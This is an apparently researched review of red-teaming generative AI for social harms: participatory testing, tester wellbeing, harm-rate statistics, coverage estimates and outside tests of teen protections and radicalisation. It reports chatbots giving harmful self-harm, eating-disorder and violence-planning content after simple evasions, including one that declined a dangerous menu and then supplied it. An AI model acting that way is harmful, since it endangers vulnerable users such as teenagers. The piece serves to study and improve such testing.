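| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Passwords and account security | Under 1% | 12% | Under 1% | 3% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | Under 1% | Under 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Images and software | Under 1% | Under 1% | None | 13% |

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open instructions don't give broader coverage than detailed ones. The comparison with DEF CON is a little unfair, because its organisers had asked for attacks on privacy and so could expect many about passwords. The last column should worry all three teams, because almost a third of the flagged conversations were about advice, which the testers hardly touched. Even this column misses some harms, because people flag answers that displease them, and a man who got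 his former wife's address would have no reason to complain.

### Testers who know the harm themselves

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues went further than STAR by recruiting only people targeted by the stereotype they were studying. Many people in South Korea look down on graduates of universities outside Seoul. The researchers asked 20 students and graduates of such universities to spend 45 minutes trying to get ChatGPT, Gemini or another chatbot to express this prejudice.

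They made 82 attacks, of which they judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 unclear. Most struggled at first and improved quickly after their first success. Many drew on their own lives. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in some neighbourhoods only wanted tutors from prestigious universities, so he asked the chatbot to imagine what such a parent would tell a friend after interviewing a tutor like him. An outsider would have been less likely to think of that scenario. But Kim and colleagues had no outsiders for comparison, and given STAR's result, there is better evidence that personal experience helps people recognise harm than that it helps them provoke it.

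Singapore's first red teaming challenge, in November and December 2024, relied on professional as well as personal knowledge. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* reports that 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, took part, along with more than 300 people online. Before the test, the experts met to decide which prejudices mattered most in each country. For example, they added caste for India and physical appearance for South Korea. They then tested four models in English and in a regional language.

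IMDA told the testers to write as ordinary users with no bad intentions, and in half a day they still collected 1,335 biased answers. Questions that invited flattering generalizations, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked particularly well. A company that tests only with hostile prompts would miss the bias that ordinary questions like these reveal.

Two figures from the challenge need careful interpretation. A single message was enough in 86% of the successful attacks, but the scoring rewarded short attacks because IMDA wanted material for automated tests. Regional languages accounted for 69% of the successes. This suggests weaker protection than in English, but the summary doesn't give the number of failed attempts in each language, and IMDA admits that the testers' language skills influenced the result.

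The American non-profit Humane Intelligence helped run the challenge and has organised similar events elsewhere. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, argue that governments should make such public red teaming a regular practice. They think companies' own teams aren't diverse enough and rely on the developer's categories of harm instead of those users would choose.

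Kennedy and colleagues' first example is a 2024 exercise with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 participants tried to make a meal planner give dangerous advice about food, a travel adviser invent facts and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then picked a team from the 30 best performers to test AI office software at a security conference. The exercises show that a public body can recruit testers widely and still find skilled ones. But Kennedy and colleagues give no counts of what the testers found, and revealing a film's plot is much less serious than harassment. Public testers will find social harms only if the organisers choose scenarios in which people could suffer them.

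UNESCO's 2025 playbook, *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, grew out of work with Humane Intelligence and presents red teaming as something people without technical training can do. Its practical examples concern gender-based violence that generative AI makes possible, and it recommends ways to respond. A women's organisation could use the playbook to test a chatbot without an invitation from the company.

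### Testing the model or the product

In most of these exercises, testers typed messages and judged the replies. To correct this focus on the model, Majumdar and colleagues propose a second level of red teaming that follows the whole system through seven stages, from conception to retirement. At the first stage, a red team would ask whether the product needs AI at all, whom it might harm and what it must never do. At the design stage, the team would examine how the parts work together and how people might misuse them.

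The makers of a dating app might want to add an AI assistant. A model-level test would check whether the assistant refuses to find a woman's address. A system-level test would first check whether the assistant needs access to other members' photographs and locations, since it can't reveal data it can't see, however cleverly someone words the request.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or evaluate collections of test prompts. They conclude that these practitioners overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and who the user is when they think about risk. This is partly because AI red teams inherited the security field's focus on hostile attackers, which leaves out harms that arise in everyday use.

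Projects also reuse each other's prompt collections. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list HarmBench, with about 2,400 test cases, among the most widely used, and Deng and colleagues took their seed prompts from it. One team's decision about what counts as harm can therefore limit many later tests. Testing single prompts also misses danger that comes from a combination of messages, as when a man mentions a court order in his first message and asks about flats in a particular street in his tenth.

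Developers can fairly reply that at least one large company agrees with the critics and was following their advice before most of this criticism appeared. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's AI red team describes its work on more than 100 products and says that red teaming should go beyond testing the model by imitating real attacks on complete systems.

Those who favor testing the model itself could also point out that thousands of products may use the same model, and its developer can't test them all. If the model refuses to compile a file on a private person, every product built on it gains some protection. Tests of the model are also easier to repeat and compare than tests of products.

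Both arguments are sound, but they don't ensure that anyone tests the finished product. Kennedy and colleagues point out that companies building apps on someone else's model may lack the skills or the will to test them, and may trust that the model is safe enough. Suppose a developer tests its model without internet access and finds that it gives only general advice about finding people. Another company then connects the model to a database of addresses and relies on the developer's test, so neither company has tested whether the two together would help a stalker find someone.

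Outsiders can't easily check how well developers red team their systems for social harms. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) examined six exercises, most of them by AI companies, and noted that the companies don't disclose all of their methods. When developers publish findings with a new model, they usually do so in a document called a system card. To judge a system card's claims about stalking or harassment, a reader would need to know whether the testers used the model alone or the finished product, which tools the system could use, and whether they tried long conversations as well as single prompts.

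Singapore's 2026 challenge shows that independent testers can work on whole applications. More than 80 experts from 14 countries had three hours to extract hidden information from seven simulated apps, first in English and then in a regional language. Everyone succeeded at least once in each language, but only six people solved all the tasks in both. The apps were more vulnerable to three of the four attack families in the regional languages than in English. For one family, the success rate was 53% in the regional languages and 22% in English.

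The hidden information stood for private data, so the challenge tested for a traditional security failure, in which someone gets information that the app should keep from them. It didn't test what a husband could do with an assistant that he had set up himself and that answers questions about the whole family's calendar. Testers need to test the whole system to find that kind of abuse, but they also have to choose the right attacker.

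### What the work does to testers

Red teamers have to think up disturbing material and keep prompting the model until it produces it, whereas content moderators review material that other people have made. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that this active role creates risks of its own. To find out whether a model will write racist propaganda, for instance, a tester may have to adopt the views and coded language of white supremacists. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews and press reports in which red teamers described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Some also reported moral injury, the distress of having acted against one's own values.

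Typing to a machine can be stressful even though no one on the other end gets hurt. Pendse and colleagues point to an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory test. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The effect was weaker, but still present, when they communicated with her only by text. Similarly, Deng and colleagues noticed that the 11 professionals in their study were more reluctant to push for harmful content when they wrote a persona as "I" than when they described somebody else. A team testing for stalking could let people write about "a man who wants to find his former wife", which might make the work easier to bear.

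There is still little direct evidence on how common lasting harm is among red teamers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found hardly any empirical research on the subject, so people who write about it rely heavily on studies of content moderators. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), a study of moderators that included clinical interviews, warns that repeated exposure to harmful content, pressure from employers and poor support could cause the same problems in red teams. It couldn't rule out that some moderators had been unwell before they took the job. According to *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), research on protecting such workers has focused on full-time moderators with formal contracts, so much less is known about crowdworkers, whom companies also hire for red teaming.

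The two exercises that measured their testers' feelings got very different results. Anthropic surveyed the people who reviewed finished attacks and received 49 responses from 15 of them. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated "upset" at 0.31 on average and "attentive" at 1.73, and some wrote that the work was fun. The survey was voluntary, so anyone who disliked the work could have ignored the survey or stopped.

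Kim and colleagues assessed their 20 participants before and after the task. Distress and negative feelings rose sharply. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma against them and thought less well of their group, though their personal self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Still, 14 of the 20 said they would have liked to continue beyond the 45 minutes. Participants also said they felt empowered by protecting others from biased AI.

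The difference between the two results is plausible because Anthropic's workers could avoid any subject that troubled them, while the Korean participants had to ask a machine to insult people like themselves. But the Korean experiment had no comparison group testing for an unrelated harm, so it can't show how much of the distress came from the personal connection. It also measured feelings right after the task. The researchers offered a week of free counselling afterwards, and nobody reported lasting distress.

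Both teams took precautions. Anthropic warned people what they might see, let them choose subjects within their own limits and encouraged breaks. Reviewers could preview each conversation and skip it. Anthropic paid them by the hour so they didn't have to rush, and gave them a chat channel where they could talk to each other and the researchers. Kim and colleagues worked with a counselling psychologist, watched participants for signs of distress, and promised full pay to anyone who stopped early. They followed the task with a breathing exercise and a conversation about how it had felt. Neither team tested whether its precautions worked, for example by leaving one out for some testers.

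Kim and colleagues also screened applicants for symptoms of trauma and turned seven away. A company that screened testers this way before a test for stalking would probably exclude some of the survivors who know most about stalking. It could still ask them to help write the harm policy and have someone else play the former husband.

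## Measuring what a red team finds and what it misses

After a red team tests a chatbot, the company usually wants a number it can compare with last month's. The most common is the harm rate, which is the share of attempts that produced a harmful result. If testers asked for a former partner's address 300 times and got it 6 times, the harm rate would be 2%.

Another 300 attempts would probably give a slightly different figure, because a chatbot's answers vary. Statisticians therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates one for a result Anthropic published about its Claude 2 model. The model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts, a rate of 1.2% with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

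Even this figure depends on what Anthropic counted. It collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported how many prompts led to harmful responses instead of how many responses were harmful. The share of harmful responses matters because users receive individual responses, but outsiders can't calculate it from the published figures.

### When a test finds nothing

Suppose the testers make 300 independent attempts and never get an address. The observed harm rate is 0/300, but the chatbot could still give out an address on another attempt.

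If the true rate is p, the chance that one attempt is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that all 300 are harmless is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so a chatbot that gives out an address once in a hundred requests would still pass the test about one time in twenty. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound, and the rule of three approximates it by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out 1%, which would mean 10,000 harmful results in a million comparable requests.

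| Attempts, none harmful | 95% upper bound | Harmful results it allows in a million comparable requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The same problem arises in medicine when a new operation has had no complications so far. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1995 medical article that recommended reporting an upper bound in such cases.

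Kaur rejects some critics' conclusion that tests of this kind are close to worthless, and the arithmetic supports her for common harms. Suppose a company wants to know whether its harm rate is still 1% or has fallen to 0.5%. A clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence for the lower rate than a single harmful answer is for the higher one, because at 1% the company should have seen about five harmful answers. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the single harmful answer is the stronger evidence. For very rare harms, a clean result is weak evidence in any test a company could afford.

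The attempts also have to be independent, but often they aren't. A team may write 30 requests and phrase each in ten ways, and a chatbot that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 within each group of ten means the 300 prompts carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, which raises the upper bound to about 2%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide. A conversation in which an expert sends a hundred messages counts as one attempt, because each message is based on the last reply.

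A team may also find nothing because it is bad at finding things. To check for this, Kaur proposes trying the same procedure on a model known to have the fault. The company could give its testers an old version of the chatbot that does hand out addresses. In Kaur's illustration, testers succeed against a faulty model nine times in ten and against an acceptable one only one time in ten, so a failed campaign is nine times as likely with the acceptable model. She found that AI laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how well their testers did against them.

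Checking whether a change has reduced harm can take thousands of prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a company needs about 3,700 prompts for each version. With 400 prompts, the number Kaur counts in the widely used HarmBench collection, the chance is about 19%.

### What the percentage counts

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two attacks on a language model. One attack succeeded on 89% of the harmful prompts and the other on 31%. But the researchers who ran the comparison had collected 392 responses to each prompt for the first attack and picked the one that looked most harmful, while they had judged the second attack on a single response. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the two percentages measure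 different things.

Either way of counting can be useful. The result of a single try is closer to what most users would see, but a stalker who wants an address will keep asking. The company needs to state which one it used, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that many studies don't make this clear.

Mistakes by the judge can change the figure even more. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 answers are harmful. A judge that catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless answers will report about 59 harmful ones, a rate of 5.9% instead of 1%. Such mistakes can also make one system look safer than another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so one system appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%.

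The "million comparable requests" in the example above are another difficulty, because testers and customers send different requests. Testers try to cause trouble, so the harm rate in their tests may be much higher than in ordinary use. The rate may be much lower for a harm that nobody thought to test.

Kaur compared two well-known sets of test prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By her measures of wording and meaning, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary users, and the test prompts might resemble malicious requests quite well. Kaur knew of no large public collection of such requests. The gap STAR found between the topics red teams covered and those of flagged conversations is a little more worrying.

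Some test prompts aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked through a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They thought that complying with the ten prompts about political activities would clearly breach the AI company's policy in only one case.

To estimate how often a failure found in testing will occur in real use, a company has to know how often people make the request that triggers it. If one conversation in 10,000 asks for a private person's address, and the chatbot gives it in 2% of those cases, it will give out about two addresses in a million conversations. Applying the 2% rate to all million conversations would wrongly predict 20,000.

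Harm rates are less useful for products that behave the same way every time. A husband on the household account who tries Drop In will normally connect, so a tester who repeated the attempt 300 times would learn almost nothing. The company needs to know how many people might do this and how severe the harm could be.

### Scoring severity

Microsoft's DREAD score is the sum of five ratings, each from 1 to 10, that cover these two questions and three others. Suppose testers have found two problems in a family safety app. One is a feature that lets the administrator follow another member's location without her knowledge, and the other is a flaw that shows every customer's email address to anyone who looks for it. A team might reasonably rate them as follows.

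| Item | Question | Covert tracking | Exposed email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | How bad is the result? | 10 | 4 |
| Reproducibility | Does it work every time? | 10 | 10 |
| Exploitability | How easy is it to do? | 9 | 7 |
| Affected users | How many people does it harm? | 1 | 10 |
| Discoverability | How easy is it to find? | 6 | 7 |
| Total | | 36 | 38 |

The company would deal with the email addresses first because of the item for affected users, although the tracking could help a man find and kill his wife. Without that item, the tracking would score 35 and the email addresses 28.

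It makes sense to ask how many people a problem affects. If two flaws expose the same kind of data, the company should start with the one that exposes more of it. But adding the ratings can let a minor harm to many people outweigh a death. Multiplying damage by affected users would make this worse, because the tracking would score 10 and the email addresses 40.

It is also unclear whom to count. The team gave this item a 1 because only a small share of the app's customers will ever track a partner secretly. But the feature harms nearly everyone who is secretly tracked with it, and some of them, such as a person with a tracker hidden in her bag, may not be users of the app. A rating based on the people tracked should be much higher.

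A simple remedy is to immediately review every finding with a damage rating of 9 or 10, regardless of its total score. Someone who works with survivors should help set that rating, because an engineer may see a location on a map as a minor data leak.

### Estimating what both teams missed

A severity score can rank only the problems that testers have found. The testers' coverage is the share of all possible harmful uses that they have found, and nobody knows the total. Ecologists face the same problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) explains that they can estimate the total by catching two samples and counting how many fish appear in both.

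Suppose two teams test a product separately. Team A finds 30 abuses and Team B finds 24, with 12 on both lists. Team B therefore found 12 of Team A's 30, or 40%. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 24 findings are 40% of the total, which must be about 60:

30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60

Together the teams found 42 different abuses (30 + 24 − 12) out of about 60, or about 70%. That leaves about 18 that neither team has found.

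For small numbers, statisticians prefer a version known as Chapman's estimate, which adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end. It gives about 59 in total. The usual 95% interval runs from about 42 to about 75, and a total of 42 would mean the teams had found everything. One pair of teams can therefore give only a rough estimate of how much remains to be found.

Software engineers have long used such estimates, treating the defects that each inspector finds as one catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which tests the method on a computer-checked proof, reports that early researchers applied it to 13 review sessions without knowing the true number of defects. A company looking for abuses also has no full list to check the estimate against.

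The estimate is too low when the teams think alike. Suppose the product has 100 harmful uses, but 40 of them would occur only to someone who has lived with an abuser, and neither team includes such a person. Both teams are then searching among the other 60, so their overlap leads to an estimate of 60 instead of 100.

Shared habits have the same effect even when either team could find everything. If both teams had worked from the same checklist, they might have had 20 findings in common instead of 12. The estimated total would then be 36, with only 2 abuses unseen. The company would think its coverage had improved, even though the two teams had found fewer different abuses between them.

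Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, notes that the estimate always rests on an assumption that the data can't test. The paper uses a related method with three lists to estimate how many events are missing from computer logs. In one simulation, events that one log couldn't record were also somewhat more likely to be missing from the others. The 95% interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, and it was hardly wider than before.

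The estimate can also be too high. If one team examines the hardware and the other the app, they will have few findings in common however thorough they are. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same finding. One team may report that a husband can listen through a speaker, and the other that a former husband can. Treating these as two abuses reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* rejects the method for software flaws found by automatic testing, partly because it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause.

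When two teams have similar backgrounds, the result is best treated as a minimum. A company should hire people who think differently because they will find more, even though this makes the overlap harder to interpret.

*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes another approach for software, which is to plant faults and see how many the testers find. For abuse testing, an evaluator can instead use a list of real cases hidden from the testers, as in the test suggested earlier for brainstorms. If the testers find 8 of 20 listed abuses, their coverage of known abuses is 40%. This method can't measure how well they find new abuses, but it doesn't require two teams to think independently.

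### Who decides what counts as harm

Every harm rate depends on somebody's judgment of what is harmful. Companies often show each answer to several raters and use the majority's label, which hides disagreement among the raters. To study this disagreement, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected ratings of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. All 350 were rated by each of 123 people in the United States, who came from several ethnic and age groups. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

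A rater's overall rating of a conversation counted as "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any question about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics or breaches of policy. Of the 36,400 overall ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Safety experts at the company also judged each conversation, and they disagreed with the majority of the raters on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" for 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened for 4%.

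Letting the experts decide instead of the majority would therefore raise the harm rate for these conversations by 26 percentage points. The sampling error with 350 conversations is about 5 points either way, so a company that reports a confidence interval without saying who judged the answers leaves out the larger source of uncertainty.

The experts weren't necessarily right. They also write the guidelines for raters, so they may have applied the company's policy more strictly than a member of the public would. But majority voting loses information whoever is right. If 40 of the 104 raters find a conversation unsafe, possibly including all 23 Black raters, it gets the same "safe" label as a conversation nobody objected to.

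Other research suggests that such patterns are common. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered some material unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women rated AI-generated images as more harmful on average than men did. Personal history may also matter. In *PluriHarms* (2026), political differences in harm ratings were larger when combined with experience of toxic behaviour online.

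A company could count an answer as harmful if most members of any one group object to it. This would protect minorities better, but it would also raise the reported harm rate and might lead the company to make its chatbot refuse more harmless requests. Some disagreement also comes from careless rating, which Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge is hard to separate from sincere differences. It seems better to publish the majority result with the share of each group that objected, and to give more weight to raters who know the harm in question. A rater who has never been stalked may see nothing wrong with an answer that explains how to work out a woman's street from her photographs.

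In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues distinguish "dissentive" risks, which people disagree about, such as hate speech, from "consentive" risks, which people agree about. Of the 104 papers they reviewed, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. They would like more attention paid to consentive risks, among which they include revealing private information. But the request for a former partner's address shows that people can disagree about revealing private information too.

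### Would another team get the same result?

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI risks for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They warn that a risk isn't low just because a red team didn't find it, and that researchers have questioned whether red teaming gives reproducible results. In their view, the outcome can depend significantly on the team's members and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use.

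Their evidence for the first two points is STAR, where belonging to the targeted group mattered more clearly when people judged answers than when they provoked them. A direct test would give several similar teams the same product and instructions and compare their results. Without such a test, a company can't tell whether its harm rate fell because the product became safer or because the team changed.

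The six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined varied widely in length. Crowdworkers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two other exercises went on for six or seven months before the model's release. Only three of the six published specific examples of harmful behaviour, and none gave its full cost. All six found problems, but none led the company to hold back the model.

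They found no standard for reporting such work, so they drew up a list of questions. A report that answered them would state:

- **The product and the aim:** which version the team tested, what safeguards it already had, who the imagined attacker was, why the team chose these harms over others, how much risk was acceptable, and what would count as success.
- **The team:** how the organisers chose its members, what they knew, how many came from outside the company, what they stood to gain, and what they were likely to overlook.
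- **The test:** the time limit, computing power, instructions, access to the model and automated tools.
- **The outcome:** what the team found, why the company is withholding any details, what the work cost, what the company will change, who is responsible for the change, and how somebody will check that it works.

Feffer and colleagues also want companies to name the important risks they knowingly left untested. This would take almost no effort and would stop readers from assuming a risk is absent because the report doesn't mention it.

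There are more proposed standards now than in 2024, but companies' reports don't seem to have improved much. Kaur's own template has 22 entries, including the exact values of x and n, the number of responses per prompt and how closely related the prompts were. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading AI models, she found only one harm rate reported with exact values of both x and n. None of the documents gave enough information to judge whether the attempts were independent. The same questions apply to the percentages that campaign groups publish from their own tests.

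### Harms that take longer than a test

A red team can record only what happens during testing, so it can miss harms that build up slowly. For example, a chatbot might agree a little too readily with a lonely man every evening for a year. A rater might find nothing to object to in any one conversation, even if the man had stopped seeing his friends by the end of the year. Other harms are delayed, such as a future government's use of old location records, or spread across a whole society, such as the harms of disinformation.

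In *Reality Check* (2025), Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues distinguish a system's first-order effects, which are its immediate outputs, from its second-order effects, which are the longer-term results of its use. They propose studying second-order effects through field testing, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over days or weeks in fairly natural conditions. Researchers record what the system does, how people respond and how their habits change. They randomly assign people to different versions so they can tell whether the product caused a change.

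Field tests and red teams can help each other. A red team might discover that a speaker gives only a faint signal when somebody connects to it remotely. A field test could then show how many people notice the signal on the first day and how many still notice it after three weeks, once they are used to the device. Someone who has spent two hours looking for ways to abuse the speaker can't judge how noticeable the signal is to these users, because she already knows what it means.

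The proposal is a position paper and reports no field test of its own. Schwartz and colleagues admit that such tests are slow and expensive, and that even a test with thousands of participants may not show what a technology does to democracy or the economy. A test of a few weeks would also be too short for the case of the lonely man. A test of a household product with hundreds of couples will probably include some abusive ones. Researchers would need to give each partner a private way to report a problem or leave, and they couldn't ethically watch abuse continue just to measure it.

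Incident data, such as complaints, court cases and reports from support services, can cover longer periods and include harm that no researcher could ethically arrange. Bengio and colleagues point to several public platforms that collect AI incidents. Incident data also shows what people actually did with a product, which a tester can't show by finding out what they could do.

Incident reports are a poor basis for estimating the rate of harm, because nobody knows how many people were harmed and didn't report it, or how many used the product in the same way without harm. Covert abuse is especially likely to be missing, since a woman who doesn't know that her husband is listening can't complain about it. A rise in reports may mean that abuse is increasing, or only that people learned what to look for from a newspaper article. A company can still use the reported cases to improve its next test,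 by adding them to the hidden list it uses to check its testers' coverage.

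## Tests by outsiders after release, and their legal risks

Campaign groups, journalists, universities and public bodies test products that are already on sale, without having to wait for complaints or for the company to publish its own results. They use the finished product as a customer would, with its menus, filters and alerts. But they usually can't see why it behaved as it did, and the company may change it during the test.

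To learn how a chatbot treats 13-year-olds, a group might have a tester open an account with a 13-year-old's birth date, keep the default settings and perhaps link the account to a second one set up as a parent's. The group writes its requests in advance so that every account gets the same ones. People then label each answer using a written rule, as in STAR, and ideally the group reports how often the labelers agreed.

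Outside testers differ in how they publish their findings. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media and technology for families, describes its process in *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. It asks the company for information before testing and shows it the findings before publishing them. The company can point out factual errors but can't edit the conclusions.

### Simulated 13-year-olds

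In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group now also called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, published a test of ChatGPT. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026), the researchers set up four accounts for simulated 13-year-olds in the UK, Ireland, the United States and Canada. They sent 120 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and illegal drugs. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained instructions, encouragement or other information that could enable the behaviour, or made the behaviour seem normal or attractive.

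By that rule, 41% of the prompts got a harmful answer. The researchers then used simple evasions on the prompts that had got harmless answers, and the total rose to 82%. That total includes the harmful answers from the first round. If both percentages refer to the same 120 prompts, the evasions worked on about 49 of the remaining 71, or 69%, which is still a bad result for a product with special protections for teenagers.

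Many answers contained warnings or crisis resources alongside the harmful information, and CCDH still counted them as harmful. In one case, ChatGPT declined to write a menu with dangerously little food, then gave an example of one anyway. Few people would object to calling that harmful, but an answer that only made drug use sound normal would be more debatable, and a single percentage counts both the same way.

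The main weakness is the small sample of prompts, which the researchers chose themselves. Even if teenagers sent exactly this mix of requests, the sampling error on the 41% would be about nine percentage points either way. The results also don't show that ChatGPT has improved since CCDH's 2025 test, when 53% of 1,200 responses were harmful. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* explains that the researchers collected those responses through the API, which developers use to reach the model directly. The 2026 test used ordinary accounts with the settings for teenagers.

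CCDH also linked each account to a simulated parent. The Irish parent received two alerts, the British parent received one, and the other two received none. All three alerts concerned suicide or self-harm, although the researchers had also asked about eating disorders and drugs.

### The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media had published a larger test of the same protections in October, after OpenAI launched them on 18 August as ChatGPT for Teens. In July and early August, the testers had tried ChatGPT on accounts registered to teenagers, so they could repeat the same prompts after the launch. The report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from each period.

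The mental health test had 390 different prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a particular kind of professional or a general medical service. The testers then recorded what each answer contained. The table gives the results for those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| What the answer contained | Before the launch | After the launch |
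|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT for Teens missed more than one in four of the cases that needed a crisis resource, a result that Common Sense Media emphasised. ChatGPT had missed 23% before the launch, and a change of three points could easily be chance. The fall in how often it gave hotline numbers is more convincing evidence of a change. For prompts about depression, the rate fell from 63% to 3%. The strengths the reviewers found included sound clinical content in many answers and firm refusals of sexual role play.

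The organisation rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe. It acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the new settings might not have caused the differences. It also didn't calculate how often its raters agreed with one another.

OpenAI replied in detail, and Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, set out both sides. The most important disagreement was about alerts to parents. Testers had opened more than a dozen new accounts and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. OpenAI answered that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Common Sense Media checked and found that some links were less than three hours old and others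 were older. It stood by its conclusion that alerts depend on an account's history.

The accounts that produced alerts had a long history of conversations about crises, but they had also been linked for weeks, so they fit either explanation. The new accounts with older links are better evidence for Common Sense Media's explanation, and it would help to know how many there were. The test was useful either way. A frightened parent who links an account in the evening may expect alerts to work that night, and OpenAI has now added the delay to its help pages.

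The test of age prediction had a similar problem. Testers spent seven days using accounts registered to 19-year-olds and mentioned, for example, being 13 and in middle school, but ChatGPT never moved them to the teenage settings. OpenAI said its system can take up to two weeks and gives users some extra protection in the meantime.

Parents can set Study Hours, a period when ChatGPT is meant to act as a tutor instead of doing the homework. Common Sense Media treated the ease of leaving this mode as a failure, but OpenAI said it had made the mode flexible on purpose, after talking to teenagers and education experts. More testing wouldn't settle this disagreement because, as with Drop In, the feature works as its maker intended.

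Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* lists Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the funders of the institute, which ran the test. This funding evidently didn't get OpenAI a good rating, but it is relevant to readers comparing the institute's ratings of rival chatbots.

### Radicalisation and elections

Most outside tests of whether chatbots help with violence start with a user who has already decided to attack someone. For example, CCDH and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys and found that eight of ten chatbots would help plan violence, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) and CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) report similar failures in later tests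 by the US Government Accountability Office and the group Tech Against Terrorism.

The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the international response to the 2019 attack on two mosques in New Zealand, tested how 11 chatbots respond at an earlier stage, when someone is exploring extremist ideas or nursing a grievance. According to Windeler and Rice's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, the team based its opening messages on research into real extremists, and a panel that included people who work with former extremists checked them. A simulated user then held a long conversation with each chatbot. AI and human judges scored the conversations, with the experts' judgment as the standard.

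In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Rice and asked how the team distinguished dangerous conversations from venting. Rice said people disagreed about this both when the team wrote the criteria and when the judges applied them. A conversation therefore counted as a failure for the chatbot if most judges said it was one, so the result doesn't show how close the vote was.

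Technology companies took part in the workshops that shaped the criteria. This makes it harder for them to dismiss a poor score, but it also gives them a say in what counts as failure. A larger weakness is that the test uses simulated users, who have no beliefs to change. It can show that a chatbot endorsed a grievance, but not whether this would have moved a real person closer to violence.

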